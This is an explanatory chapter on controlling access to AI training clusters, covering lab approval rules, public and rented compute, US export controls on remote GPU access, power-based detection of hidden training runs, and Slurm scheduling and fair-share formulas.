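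Every approval system also needs an emergency bypass. If the file system fails at three in the morning and the only engineer awake lacks permission to repair it, the laboratory could lose a day of training waiting for an approver. Emergency access requires a declared emergency and a credential that the laboratory stores separately. It gives broad rights for a short time and alerts other staff. Emergency access stops working as a safeguard when engineers use it for convenience, and an attacker might cause a fault to trigger it. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses as unfinished work.

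The power to stop a job needs less protection than the power to access the weights, because a mistaken stop wastes some compute, while a leak can't be reversed. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on-call teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The laboratory should still record who stops which jobs, since a saboteur would value that power too.

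### The confused deputy

A program with correct permissions can still do damage by using them for someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

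The compiler had two sets of rights, its own and the user's, and could not specify which set to use for each file. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sets. The rules for opening a file became so complicated that one version had fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The example cluster might have a service that can read all checkpoints and converts them into a format for testing. Suppose a contractor who isn't allowed to read weights asks it to convert a pretraining checkpoint and put the result in his own folder. If the service checks only its own permission, he gets the weights. Kubernetes can create the same problem without such a service. Someone who is allowed to create jobs in one section of a cluster can normally run them under any service account in that section, including an account that can read files she can't.

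Hardy treats the Trojan horse, a program that misuses the rights of whoever runs it, as a companion problem. If the evaluation researcher can read 40 checkpoints and her job needs one, a job that inherits all her rights exposes the other 39 to any hidden code in the packages it loads. The problem here is that the job has too many rights, not that there is confusion about whose rights it is using.

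Lecture notes from the University of Washington list three remedies for the confused deputy. The program can switch to the user's identity, check the user's rights to each file, or receive a capability, which is a reference that identifies a file and permits its use. Checking each file is unsafe if someone can swap the file between the check and the use. With capabilities, the contractor would have to give the conversion service a capability for the checkpoint, and he doesn't have one. The control plane could likewise give the evaluation job a capability to read one checkpoint and nothing else, so the Trojan horse couldn't read the other 39.

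Hardy thought capabilities should be the foundation of a system. His employer, Key Logic, had built one that way, so he had a stake in that view. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes got the disadvantages of both. His warning applies to most training clusters, because Linux and the software on top of it mainly use traditional permissions. A capability limits which checkpoint a job can read, but the job can still send that checkpoint somewhere else.

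### An access matrix for the example cluster

The example laboratory might give its four teams these permissions:

| Team | Read weights | Read training data | Reach the internet | Use more than 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Its own tasks only | No | With approval |
| Evaluation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Safety | Yes | With approval | No | No |

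The pretraining team needs the permission in the last column for its 768-GPU run. The evaluation team has internet access because it downloads new benchmarks and tests models that search the web. All four teams can read weights because they need to for their work. The GPU column lists the maximum size of a single job, which is separate from each team's share of the cluster.

The evaluation researcher submits a job on two nodes that will load last night's checkpoint, download a set of programming problems with the packages they require, and run the test. The job passes every rule: she has logged in properly, her own code carries a valid signature, her team may read weights and reach the internet, and 16 GPUs is far below the limit. The laboratory should still refuse it, because the job would have access to the weights and the internet at the same time, and a single malicious package could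 send the checkpoint out of the cluster.

Changing individual cells can't solve this. Let *W* be 1 if the evaluation team may read weights and 0 if not, and let *I* be the same for the internet. If the laboratory checks the two separately, a job that wants both may run when

*W* × *I* = 1

The team needs some jobs that read weights and others that use the internet, so *W* and *I* must both be 1. The product is then 1, and the dangerous job passes. The laboratory needs an additional rule to block any single job that requests both weights and internet access. Admission control is a natural place for this rule, since the whole request is available there.

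The researcher can still run her test by splitting it into two jobs. One downloads the problems and packages without access to the weights. Once the files have been checked, the other runs the model without access to the internet. But if the job with the weights copies them into a shared folder that the job with internet access can read, the weights can leave the cluster in two permitted steps. To prevent this, the storage system would have to treat every file written by a job that has read the weights as if it contained them. After a few weeks, this restriction would cover nearly everything the evaluation team produces, including tables of test scores, and somebody would have to clear the harmless files for wider use.

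### How the published rules have changed

OpenAI's 2024 account describes access rules that vary by resource and are stricter for sensitive ones, such as the storage that holds model weights. AccessManager sends each request to the approvers set by policy for that resource. Admission rules and network limits also apply, but the account does not describe stricter ones for particular models.

By August 2026 OpenAI had made its rules depend much more on what a job does and which model it runs. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused frontier models in its research clusters in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed workloads one at a time before letting them resume. Model-written and other untrusted code must now run in stronger sandboxes. The strictest requirements apply to all work on hacking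 skills and to anything involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a controlled cache for specific tasks. Other research workloads need individual approval for internet access.

Anthropic made similar changes over the spring and summer of 2026. Its internal services must now verify each other's identity before communicating, and it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The protection against insiders that it recommends to the industry would probably require strict internal divisions, controls or monitoring. Anthropic has begun to restrict some information internally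 as it grows. It previously gave its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees.

Anthropic's safety roadmap of October 2026 also sets a goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. Such records could reveal misuse of a permission but would not prevent it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, recommends security levels that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. These levels are targets for protecting a model as a whole, so they do not specify which jobs a given researcher may run.

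### What approvals cost researchers

Researchers object that approvals slow down experiments, and they are right. Twenty one-hour experiments run in sequence, each based on the last result, take 20 hours, or 30 hours if every run waits 30 minutes for approval. The approver also loses time and will probably read requests less carefully after the fifteenth of the day.

OpenAI's recent experience gives the objection some support. The company said that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to resume. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. But these burdens came from rebuilding an environment in a hurry and monitoring models at work, so they are poor evidence about the burden of an ordinary approval. Anthropic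 claimed in 2025 that its stricter code reviews had not significantly reduced engineering speed, but gave no figure. It has since built prototype environments with extreme security to test how much they reduce productivity, but its roadmap gives no results. Neither company says how long its staff wait for permission to run a job.

A laboratory can avoid many of the delays with pre-approved templates. Two people approve a type of job once, including its code version, container, network settings and maximum size. Researchers can then run it as often as they like and change only listed settings, such as the benchmark or the checkpoint. In the example above, one 30-minute approval for the whole series would bring the total to 20.5 hours. The template has to strictly limit the values those settings accept, because a field that accepts any command would let the researcher run any program under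 an old approval.

Templates suit evaluation especially well, since it involves many similar jobs. Pretraining involves few jobs, so a person can approve each one. On Acme's Kalos cluster, this would have interrupted only about one submission in 31. Exempting all small jobs from checks would be a mistake, though, because an evaluation job on two nodes can read the same weights as a pretraining run on 96.

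Another common way to reduce the wait for approval is to set up a separate low-risk zone with small models, public data and no frontier weights. Researchers can install new packages and use the internet there without asking anyone, and mistakes are less risky. Once the code works, they submit it for review and run it in the restricted part of the cluster. This probably removes most of the waiting from early debugging, when code changes fastest.

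A small model helps less with research that depends on a frontier model's behaviour, because it may not behave the same way. This would affect the example cluster's safety team most, since it has to inspect the model's weights and often writes a new program for each question. Writing new programs also makes templates less useful to the team. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads into its new environments first. A laboratory with strict approvals could similarly give its safety team the fastest reviewers, even if, as in the example, the team uses only 64 of 1,024 GPUs.

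## Who may use public and rented clusters

An AI laboratory mostly decides whether its own staff may use its cluster, and it can check each job they submit. Public supercomputers and commercial clouds take most of their users from outside. Their operators usually decide once whether to approve a project or customer account, and its users then choose their own code and data. These operators therefore tend to know who holds the project or account and how much compute it gets, but much less about what its jobs do.

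### How public supercomputers choose projects

Governments fund public AI supercomputers for researchers and small companies that could not afford the same work on a commercial cloud. Applicants must show that they belong to an eligible institution, describe the project, and justify the GPU-hours they request. For larger requests, expert reviewers judge whether the work is worthwhile and whether the code is ready to run. A successful project gets a budget and an end date, and usually has to report its results.

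The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot gives projects time on existing public supercomputers, and cloud credits and other help that companies donate. It was open to researchers and teachers at US institutions, and its first call favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI.

The European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers jointly through a body called EuroHPC. Its AI Factories combine these machines with advice for users, and are aimed more at business than NAIRR is. In 2025, EuroHPC opened three routes for companies. The smallest offered 5,000 GPU-hours, the next up to 50,000, and the largest more than that. Applicants for the small awards could expect an answer within days. University researchers applied through separate calls.

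Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In 2025, the resource's entry route offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours for a project of about three months. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) reports that the Bristol machine's designers expected many users to come from commercial clouds, so they planned for access through web-based notebooks as well as the command line. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, also uses the machine.

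Funders revise such limits from call to call, but the sizes indicate what these programmes are for. The 1,024-GPU example cluster would use up 50,000 GPU-hours in about two days, but *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports using fewer GPU-hours than that for further pretraining. A small company could therefore adapt a useful model on a mid-sized award, but nobody could pretrain a frontier model on one.

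The size of a compute award is a poor guide to how much harm the recipient could do with it, because retraining an open model to drop its safeguards takes very little compute. Reviewers can reject a proposal that describes such work, but they can do little about an applicant who describes something else, since they approve a written plan and don't see the jobs that follow.

### What stolen accounts allowed in May 2020

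Reviewing projects also doesn't stop an intruder who takes over an approved user's account. On 11 May 2020, the operators of ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, closed it to users after finding that somebody had broken into its login nodes. Within days, centres in Germany and Switzerland also took systems offline, including machines in Stuttgart, Jülich and Munich.

Researchers normally reached these systems through SSH, a program for logging in to a remote computer. SSH can accept a private key, which is a small file, instead of a password. Many researchers had accounts at several centres and sometimes stored the key for one centre in their files at another. An attacker who controlled the centre where the key was stored could copy it and log in to the other centre as that researcher. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that attackers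 had moved between sites with stolen SSH credentials.

An intruder with a stolen account could read its owner's project files and use up her remaining GPU-hours. Outside analysts thought the attackers had then used a flaw in the Linux kernel to become administrators. That would have exposed everyone else's files on the same machine, including more keys. At some sites the attackers mined Monero, a cryptocurrency. Their motive at other sites is less clear, and early speculation that they wanted research on COVID-19 was never publicly confirmed.

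ARCHER's operators couldn't tell which keys the attackers had copied, so they replaced every user's password and key before reopening. Requiring a second proof of identity would have made a copied key much less useful, but it would not have fixed the flaw in the kernel.

The designers of Isambard-AI chose a different kind of login. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) combines federated sign-on with a zero-trust design. Under federated sign-on, a user logs in through her own university, which confirms her identity to the supercomputer. Under zero trust, a service checks each request, even if it comes from inside the network. Users then have fewer long-lived keys to lose, and a university can cut off somebody who leaves, but the supercomputer's security now depends on how carefully each university protects its accounts.

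### How Isambard-AI separates its tenants

When strangers share a machine, the operator needs to keep their jobs separate. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, describe how they did this on a group of Isambard-AI's nodes. They used Kubernetes for two kinds of work that fit badly into an ordinary queue: analysis of sensitive data, such as medical records, and long-running AI models in sandboxes. Slurm still runs the largest jobs on the machine.

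Isambard-AI's back-end network, called Slingshot, uses RDMA, which bypasses the operating system, so Kubernetes' usual network rules have no effect on its traffic. Containers on the same node would also share access to the node's network cards. Watson and colleagues therefore adapted an earlier design that puts the check in the network hardware:

1. The control plane reserves a number for each job, which marks a private section of the network.
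2. When a container starts, a plug-in tells the network card which number that container may use. It identifies the container by its network namespace, a label that the kernel assigns and that programs inside the container can't change.
3. The card adds the number to every packet the container sends.
4. The switches deliver a packet only to a destination with the same number, and the receiving card checks it again.

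Two containers with the same number could communicate until the team changed the number on one of them. The team then gave a third container the number and service identifier of one of the others, as if an attacker had stolen them. The third container still couldn't connect, because it had the wrong namespace. Watson and colleagues rightly call this a preliminary penetration test, since it covers only one simple attack.

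The protection barely reduced speed. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds under Kubernetes with or without the private sections, compared with 2.22 microseconds without Kubernetes. Large transfers reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second either way.

For medical data, the design adds a second boundary. A hospital or university keeps its own secure research environment and sends jobs to a closed area of the supercomputer. The part that does the computing has no direct connection to the public internet, and requests reach it through a proxy. The data's owner still controls who may use the data and which jobs run.

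The system's weakest point is that jobs that need Slingshot run with elevated privileges, because they have to load files from the host. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a broad attack surface and undermines the isolation. An attacker who used those privileges to take over the node could probably change the network card's settings, which would make the namespace check useless. Each card also has room for only three of the permissions that the containers need. The team demonstrated the working system on nodes it had closed to ordinary users, so the system has not been tested against a hostile tenant.

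### What a commercial provider checks

A commercial provider mainly wants to know whether the customer will pay and whether the law allows the sale. It has no reviewers to judge whether a project is worthwhile. For a few GPUs, a payment card and an email address may be enough. A customer who wants thousands of GPUs negotiates a contract, which gives the provider time to look into the customer and its owners.

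Providers compare customers' names with government sanctions lists, and their terms typically forbid uses such as attacking other systems. The name check does little to stop a new company that is not yet listed. Providers seldom inspect a customer's code beforehand, so the terms mostly give them a reason to close an account after something has gone wrong.

Customers also need to know what they share with other tenants. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* distinguishes bare metal, where a tenant rents the physical machine, from virtual machines, where software called a hypervisor divides the machine. According to NVIDIA, bare metal gives the best isolation on a node but costs the most. NVIDIA expects virtual machines to suit most needs and advises providers to put only one tenant on each physical node where they can. Tenants who can send commands to a Kubernetes control plane should each have their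 own.

A machine needs to be cleaned between tenants even when each tenant rents the whole machine. NVIDIA tells operators to wipe the memory and local drives, and to return the firmware (the software built into each device) to a known good state, because malicious firmware could survive an ordinary reinstallation.

Bare metal also gives the provider less opportunity to watch programs from inside the machine, because the tenant controls the operating system. Laboratories with valuable weights want this, but it makes it harder for the provider to notice a customer who is breaking the rules.

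### US law on remote use

US export law has traditionally dealt with things that cross a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. It had also advised that a company which only sells computing time isn't sending its customer any goods, software or technology, so the controls did not cover the service. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies unable to buy the best chips could then apparently rent them in other countries, and that chip imports to Southeast Asia rose.

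In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and no final rule appears to have followed. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the government, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors evidently did not think existing law made it safe for providers to report.

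The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and issued the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers chips used to train models for others. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* that selling chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a licence if the seller knew both that the provider would train models for companies from certain countries and that a model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Chip dealers will rarely know that a model has such a use.

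BIS went much further in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. It applies to data centres outside the United States that provide a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia or Iran. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence, and so does an operator that starts serving these customers with chips it already has.

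The limit depends on total processing performance, or TPP. For each chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

and the rule applies when the chips available to all the covered customers add up to more than 12 million. One Nvidia H100 counts for 15,832, so National Law Review puts the limit at 758 of them. If the example cluster used H100s and stood in Malaysia, its owner could rent 757 GPUs to Chinese companies without reaching the limit. The 768-GPU pretraining run would be just over it. Splitting that run between two buildings wouldn't help, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

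A smaller rental can still break an older rule, as BIS now reads it. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" from one of these countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says BIS applies this to a data centre where such a company is the remote user of more than half the computing. If a Chinese company rented 600 of the example cluster's 1,024 GPUs, it would use only 9.5 million TPP but 59 percent of the cluster. BIS claims the older rule always meant this and invites companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

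The new rule requires chip sellers to obtain a data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt first. Holland & Knight notes that the rule also covers longer chains, such as a Singaporean company renting the GPUs to train a model for a Chinese one.

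Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides Chinese firms with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that US authorities suspect the company of diverting chips to China and that Commerce Department agents have made on-site checks. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but the count does not show who is using them.

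The rule leaves several ways open. It doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. It exempts computing that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. It also limits how much computing a customer has at one time, without limiting for how long. With 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If a training run achieved 40 percent of that speed, it would perform

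7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

in a year. That is enough for a large model, though probably too slow for a company trying to keep up with the frontier.

Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the power to enforce all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. BIS now treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer of the chips, which existing law covers. That argument is stronger when an operator installs new chips for a Chinese customer than when it only changes which customers can log in to old ones.

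The *Remote Access Security Act* would settle much of the dispute by adding remote access to the export-control statute. The bill passed the House 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and then went to the Senate Banking Committee. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
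|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule | Makes US cloud providers verify foreign customers | Proposed January 2024; apparently never made final |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Licenses chips worldwide and some weights | Issued January 2025; never enforced; formally rescinded 19 November 2026 |
| BIS policy statement on training | Warns of licences where a model has military-intelligence or weapons uses | Guidance of 13 May 2025, now overshadowed by the November rule |
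| Remote-access rule | Licenses chips for data centres that serve covered companies above 12 million TPP | In force since 19 November 2026; comments close 19 January 2027; data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives BIS express power over remote access | Passed the House 12 January 2026; not law |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets providers report suspected misuse | Introduced June 2026 |

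When the United States ended the Diffusion Rule, it also dropped its specific export control on model weights. A foreign customer who trains a model on rented chips in a US data centre therefore no longer faces that control when taking the weights home, although sanctions and controls on military uses may still apply.

### What EU and Chinese rules add

European law puts the main duty on the model's developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. The year-long run in the calculation above would fall just short of that threshold. The developer of a model above it must notify the European Commission and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Under NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security, cloud and data-centre companies must manage security risks and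 report serious incidents. Neither law requires a provider to find out which of its tenants is training a large model.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to obtain users' real identities for many network services, and Chinese cloud providers generally ask for them before opening an account. A provider in China is therefore likely to know who its customer is. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public but exempt research that stays inside an organisation, so they give the authorities little information about training before a model is released.

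### How a provider could recognise a training run

All these rules would be easier to enforce if providers could tell what their tenants were running. A provider could read the code, but customers would object, and on bare metal it might not be able to. It can still learn something about a workload without reading the code, because different workloads use the hardware differently.

Training repeats a cycle of calculating, exchanging data and updating weights thousands of times. Power use rises and falls with each cycle, and because the GPUs work in step, the pattern can be visible in a whole building's electricity supply. Inference responds to requests as they arrive, so its load is usually less regular. Telemetry, meaning automatic measurements of the hardware, can also include how busy each GPU is, how much memory it uses and how much data it sends.

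Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an early test in 2022, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from the university's Supercloud computer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that classifiers trained on these records reached 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, which seems too generous because the test was to tell AI workloads apart by model type. The users also had no reason to hide what they were running.

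The later *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests detection of disguised training, using more than 1,400 labelled records of measurements that software can read from the hardware. Of its 93 training workloads, 59 imitate inference or ordinary computing. This is a much harder set of examples than Supercloud's, but the approach still relies on readings from the monitored machine, which a tenant with control of a bare-metal node could falsify.

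Measuring the electricity from outside avoids that problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU to measure the current ten million times a second. The researchers recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The weight update at the end of each training cycle was especially easy to recognise.

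The classifier's average F1 score was 0.955. For each type of workload,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the classifier's detections that are correct and recall is the share of real cases it finds. Averaging the scores equally over the three types prevents good results on a common type from hiding bad results on a rare one.

The researchers then tried four ways of making training look like inference. They trained a tougher detector on three of the disguises, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this for each disguise. It caught at least 99 percent of training runs for three of the four disguises and did less well on the other. This is good evidence that the signal exists and is hard to hide on a single GPU. But a provider would need many such probes, or a method that works on the combined power draw of thousands of GPUs.

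Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried the second approach on simulated data. Their detector looks for the rhythm of the training cycle in the power use of a whole facility. The rhythm can drift, so they use a Viterbi tracker, an algorithm that finds the most likely path through a series of uncertain observations. Roughly speaking, it chooses the rhythm *f* at each moment *t* to maximise

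Σ [strength(*fₜ*) − penalty(*fₜ*, *fₜ*₋₁)]

where the first term is how strongly the power varies at that rhythm, and the second discourages sudden jumps. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

When the operator did not disguise training, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases without training. Only one of eight disguises worked. It drastically varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the tracker still detected at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small tests, the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model with this disguise.

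Simulated data can leave out much of what happens in a real building, such as dozens of tenants starting and stopping jobs. Repairs and changes in cooling would also affect real meter readings. But Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator is cheating, as a government checking an international agreement might have to. An honest provider that suspects a tenant is in a better position because it can put a meter on that tenant's racks.

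Even a small error rate matters when few customers are doing anything wrong. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 customers are secretly training. A detector as accurate as the tracker was on undisguised workloads would find 9.6 of them on average. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 990, or 9.9 customers, so about half of its alarms would be false. The provider would need a second check before it cut anyone off.

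Telemetry also gives providers only part of the information they need to apply the law. Training is legal for most customers, and power readings don't show who owns the company that ordered it. The exemption for recommender systems does depend on the workload, but these systems are often neural networks and need training too. The H200 experiment used language models and non-AI programs, so it gives little evidence about whether a provider could tell an exempt customer from one training a chatbot.

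Customers can also avoid classification by splitting a workload across several accounts, providers or clusters, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes. Monitoring one cluster doesn't show what a customer runs on others, so providers would have to share their records or report them to somebody who could combine them.

### Privacy and verification

Customers have good reasons to object to this kind of monitoring. A laboratory's power trace could reveal when it starts a large run and how well its hardware is working. The Supercloud results suggest that detailed measurements can also reveal what type of model a customer is using. A competitor might find that useful, and the cloud company may itself be a competitor, since the largest ones develop AI models. Hospitals and defence companies may also have duties of confidentiality.

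The case for verification is that a limit on training does little if nobody can check who exceeds it. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. To bill customers and run their data centres, providers already record much of what a basic check would need, including chip-hours, chip types and how the customer has connected the chips. Customers could also declare what they intend to run, and the provider would compare the declaration with these records.

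That proposal is persuasive for very large customers. A company that runs 10,000 GPUs continuously for two months should expect its provider to notice, and asking what they are for reveals little more. The proposal is less persuasive for a university group with a few nodes, whose work falls below most training thresholds. Even if a provider already collects data for billing, its customers haven't necessarily agreed to let a government use it.

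A provider could limit the intrusion by first comparing tenants' declarations with their billing records, and taking detailed measurements only when the two disagree. In 2020, such a comparison might have exposed a climate project whose account was suddenly mining cryptocurrency. It would be less useful against a tenant who declares a training run truthfully but lies about who will receive the model. The provider would have to investigate the tenant's owners and contracts to discover that lie.

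## How the scheduler divides the GPUs

A laboratory that has approved a job, or a provider that has accepted a customer, still has to decide when each job runs and on which GPUs. The four teams on the example cluster will often want more than 1,024 GPUs in total, so some jobs have to wait. The scheduler chooses which jobs wait, following rules that laboratory staff have written into its configuration.

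### Quotas, queues and priorities

A quota limits how many GPUs a team can hold at once. Strict quotas can leave GPUs idle, so many operators let teams borrow them. In DeepShare, the scheduler that Wang and colleagues built, teams label each job as guaranteed or best-effort. Guaranteed jobs count against the quota, and DeepShare never stops one to make room for another. Best-effort jobs run on spare GPUs, up to twice the team's quota by default, and lose them when a guaranteed job needs them.

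Borrowing works badly for a single very large job. The pretraining team's 768-GPU run is bigger than its quota of 640, so it could never run as a guaranteed job under DeepShare's rules. The team would have to submit the whole run as best-effort, and a small guaranteed job from the evaluation team could then stop work on all 768 GPUs, not just the 128 borrowed ones. The laboratory could instead raise the pretraining quota for a month, or make an advance reservation, which sets nodes aside for a named job. Either way, the teams have to agree before the job is submitted.

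In Slurm, jobs wait in partitions, which are queues attached to groups of nodes. Several partitions can cover the same nodes, and administrators can rank them in tiers. Slurm first considers jobs that can preempt others, then jobs with a reservation, then jobs in higher-tier partitions. It compares priority scores only after that, so the job with the highest score may not be the first one it considers.

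Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* calculates the score as a weighted sum. Without its less common terms, the formula is

priority = *w*₁ × age + *w*₂ × fair share + *w*₃ × size + *w*₄ × partition + *w*₅ × quality of service − nice

The first five factors range from 0 to 1, and administrators choose the weights. The age factor grows while a job waits and reaches its maximum after seven days by default. The size factor normally favours larger jobs, though administrators can reverse that. Quality of service is a label such as "urgent". Users can set a nice value to move their own jobs down the queue, but only privileged users can use it to move a job up.

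One of Slurm's sample configurations sets the weight for fair share to 10,000, the weights for age, size and partition to 1,000 each, and the weight for quality of service to zero. With those weights, a team's past use of the cluster counts up to ten times as much as its job's waiting time.

### How past use affects priority

Slurm's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* turns past use into a number between 0 and 1. In its simple form,

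F = 2^(−U/S)

where *S* is the team's agreed share of the cluster and *U* is its portion of everyone's recent use. The reinforcement-learning team has 256 of 1,024 GPUs, so its *S* is 0.25. If it has recently used half the cluster, *U* is 0.5 and *F* is 2⁻², or 0.25. At *U* = 0.1, *F* is about 0.76. A team that has used exactly its share gets 0.5.

Under the sample weights, these two values of *F* give jobs 2,500 and about 7,600 points. Waiting can add at most 1,000, so a job from the overserved team can't close the gap by waiting alone. The job also gains points as the team's past use counts for less. By default, an hour of use counts half as much after a week and a quarter as much after two. If the reinforcement-learning team ran nothing for a week while the cluster stayed equally busy, its *U* would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and its *F* would rise to 0.5.

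This formula only changes the order of the queue. Unlike a quota, it doesn't cap a team's usage, so a team far above its share can still run jobs on nodes that nobody else wants. But if long jobs already hold the GPUs, a team below its share has to wait.

The full formula also counts part of colleagues' usage against each user. In Slurm's worked example, a user allotted 5 percent of the machine has never run a job, but someone on the same account has used 25 percent. The user who has never run a job gets an *F* of 0.125 instead of 1.

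Administrators also have to decide what counts as use. Slurm counts processor time by default, which makes little sense on a GPU cluster because a job that took eight GPUs and one processor core would be counted as using only the core. Slurm lets administrators assign a weight to each GPU, and on a training cluster they should do so before relying on any fair-share number.

Since version 19.05, Slurm has used a different method by default, which Slurm's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* describes. It compares teams by *S*/*U*, puts them in order, and then ranks the users inside each team. A user's factor is their rank divided by the number of users, with the highest rank scoring 1. Suppose each team on the example cluster has five researchers and these records of recent use:

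| Team | Share *S* | Recent use *U* | *S*/*U* | Classic *F* for the team | Fair Tree factors of its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.0625 | 0.02 | 3.13 | 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| Pretraining | 0.625 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Safety | 0.0625 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

Fair Tree ranks every member of an underserved team ahead of every member of a better-served one, which the classic formula does not always do when accounts are nested. But Fair Tree's ranks don't reflect the size of the difference between teams. The safety team is only slightly worse placed than the reinforcement-learning team under the classic formula, yet under Fair Tree a safety researcher who has run nothing still ranks below the heaviest user in reinforcement learning. Slurm's documentation suggests giving fair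 share a much smaller weight with Fair Tree, and an administrator who kept the old weight of 10,000 would give these ranks far too much influence.

### Starting all the nodes together

Once the scheduler has chosen the next job, it needs to allocate all of that job's nodes together. Suppose two jobs on the example cluster need 96 nodes each, and the scheduler hands out nodes one at a time until each job has 64. Both jobs then wait for 32 more. Neither can train, because every step needs results from all 96 nodes, and neither releases the nodes it has. All 1,024 GPUs sit idle until somebody intervenes.

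The standard Kubernetes scheduler can cause this deadlock because it places pods, the small groups of containers that Kubernetes manages, one at a time. Kubernetes' *PodGroup Scheduling* warns that two training jobs can block each other in this way. Kueue's *Setup All-or-nothing with ready Pods* notes that the same two jobs could both finish if they ran one after the other. Kueue is an add-on that holds Kubernetes jobs until there is room for them.

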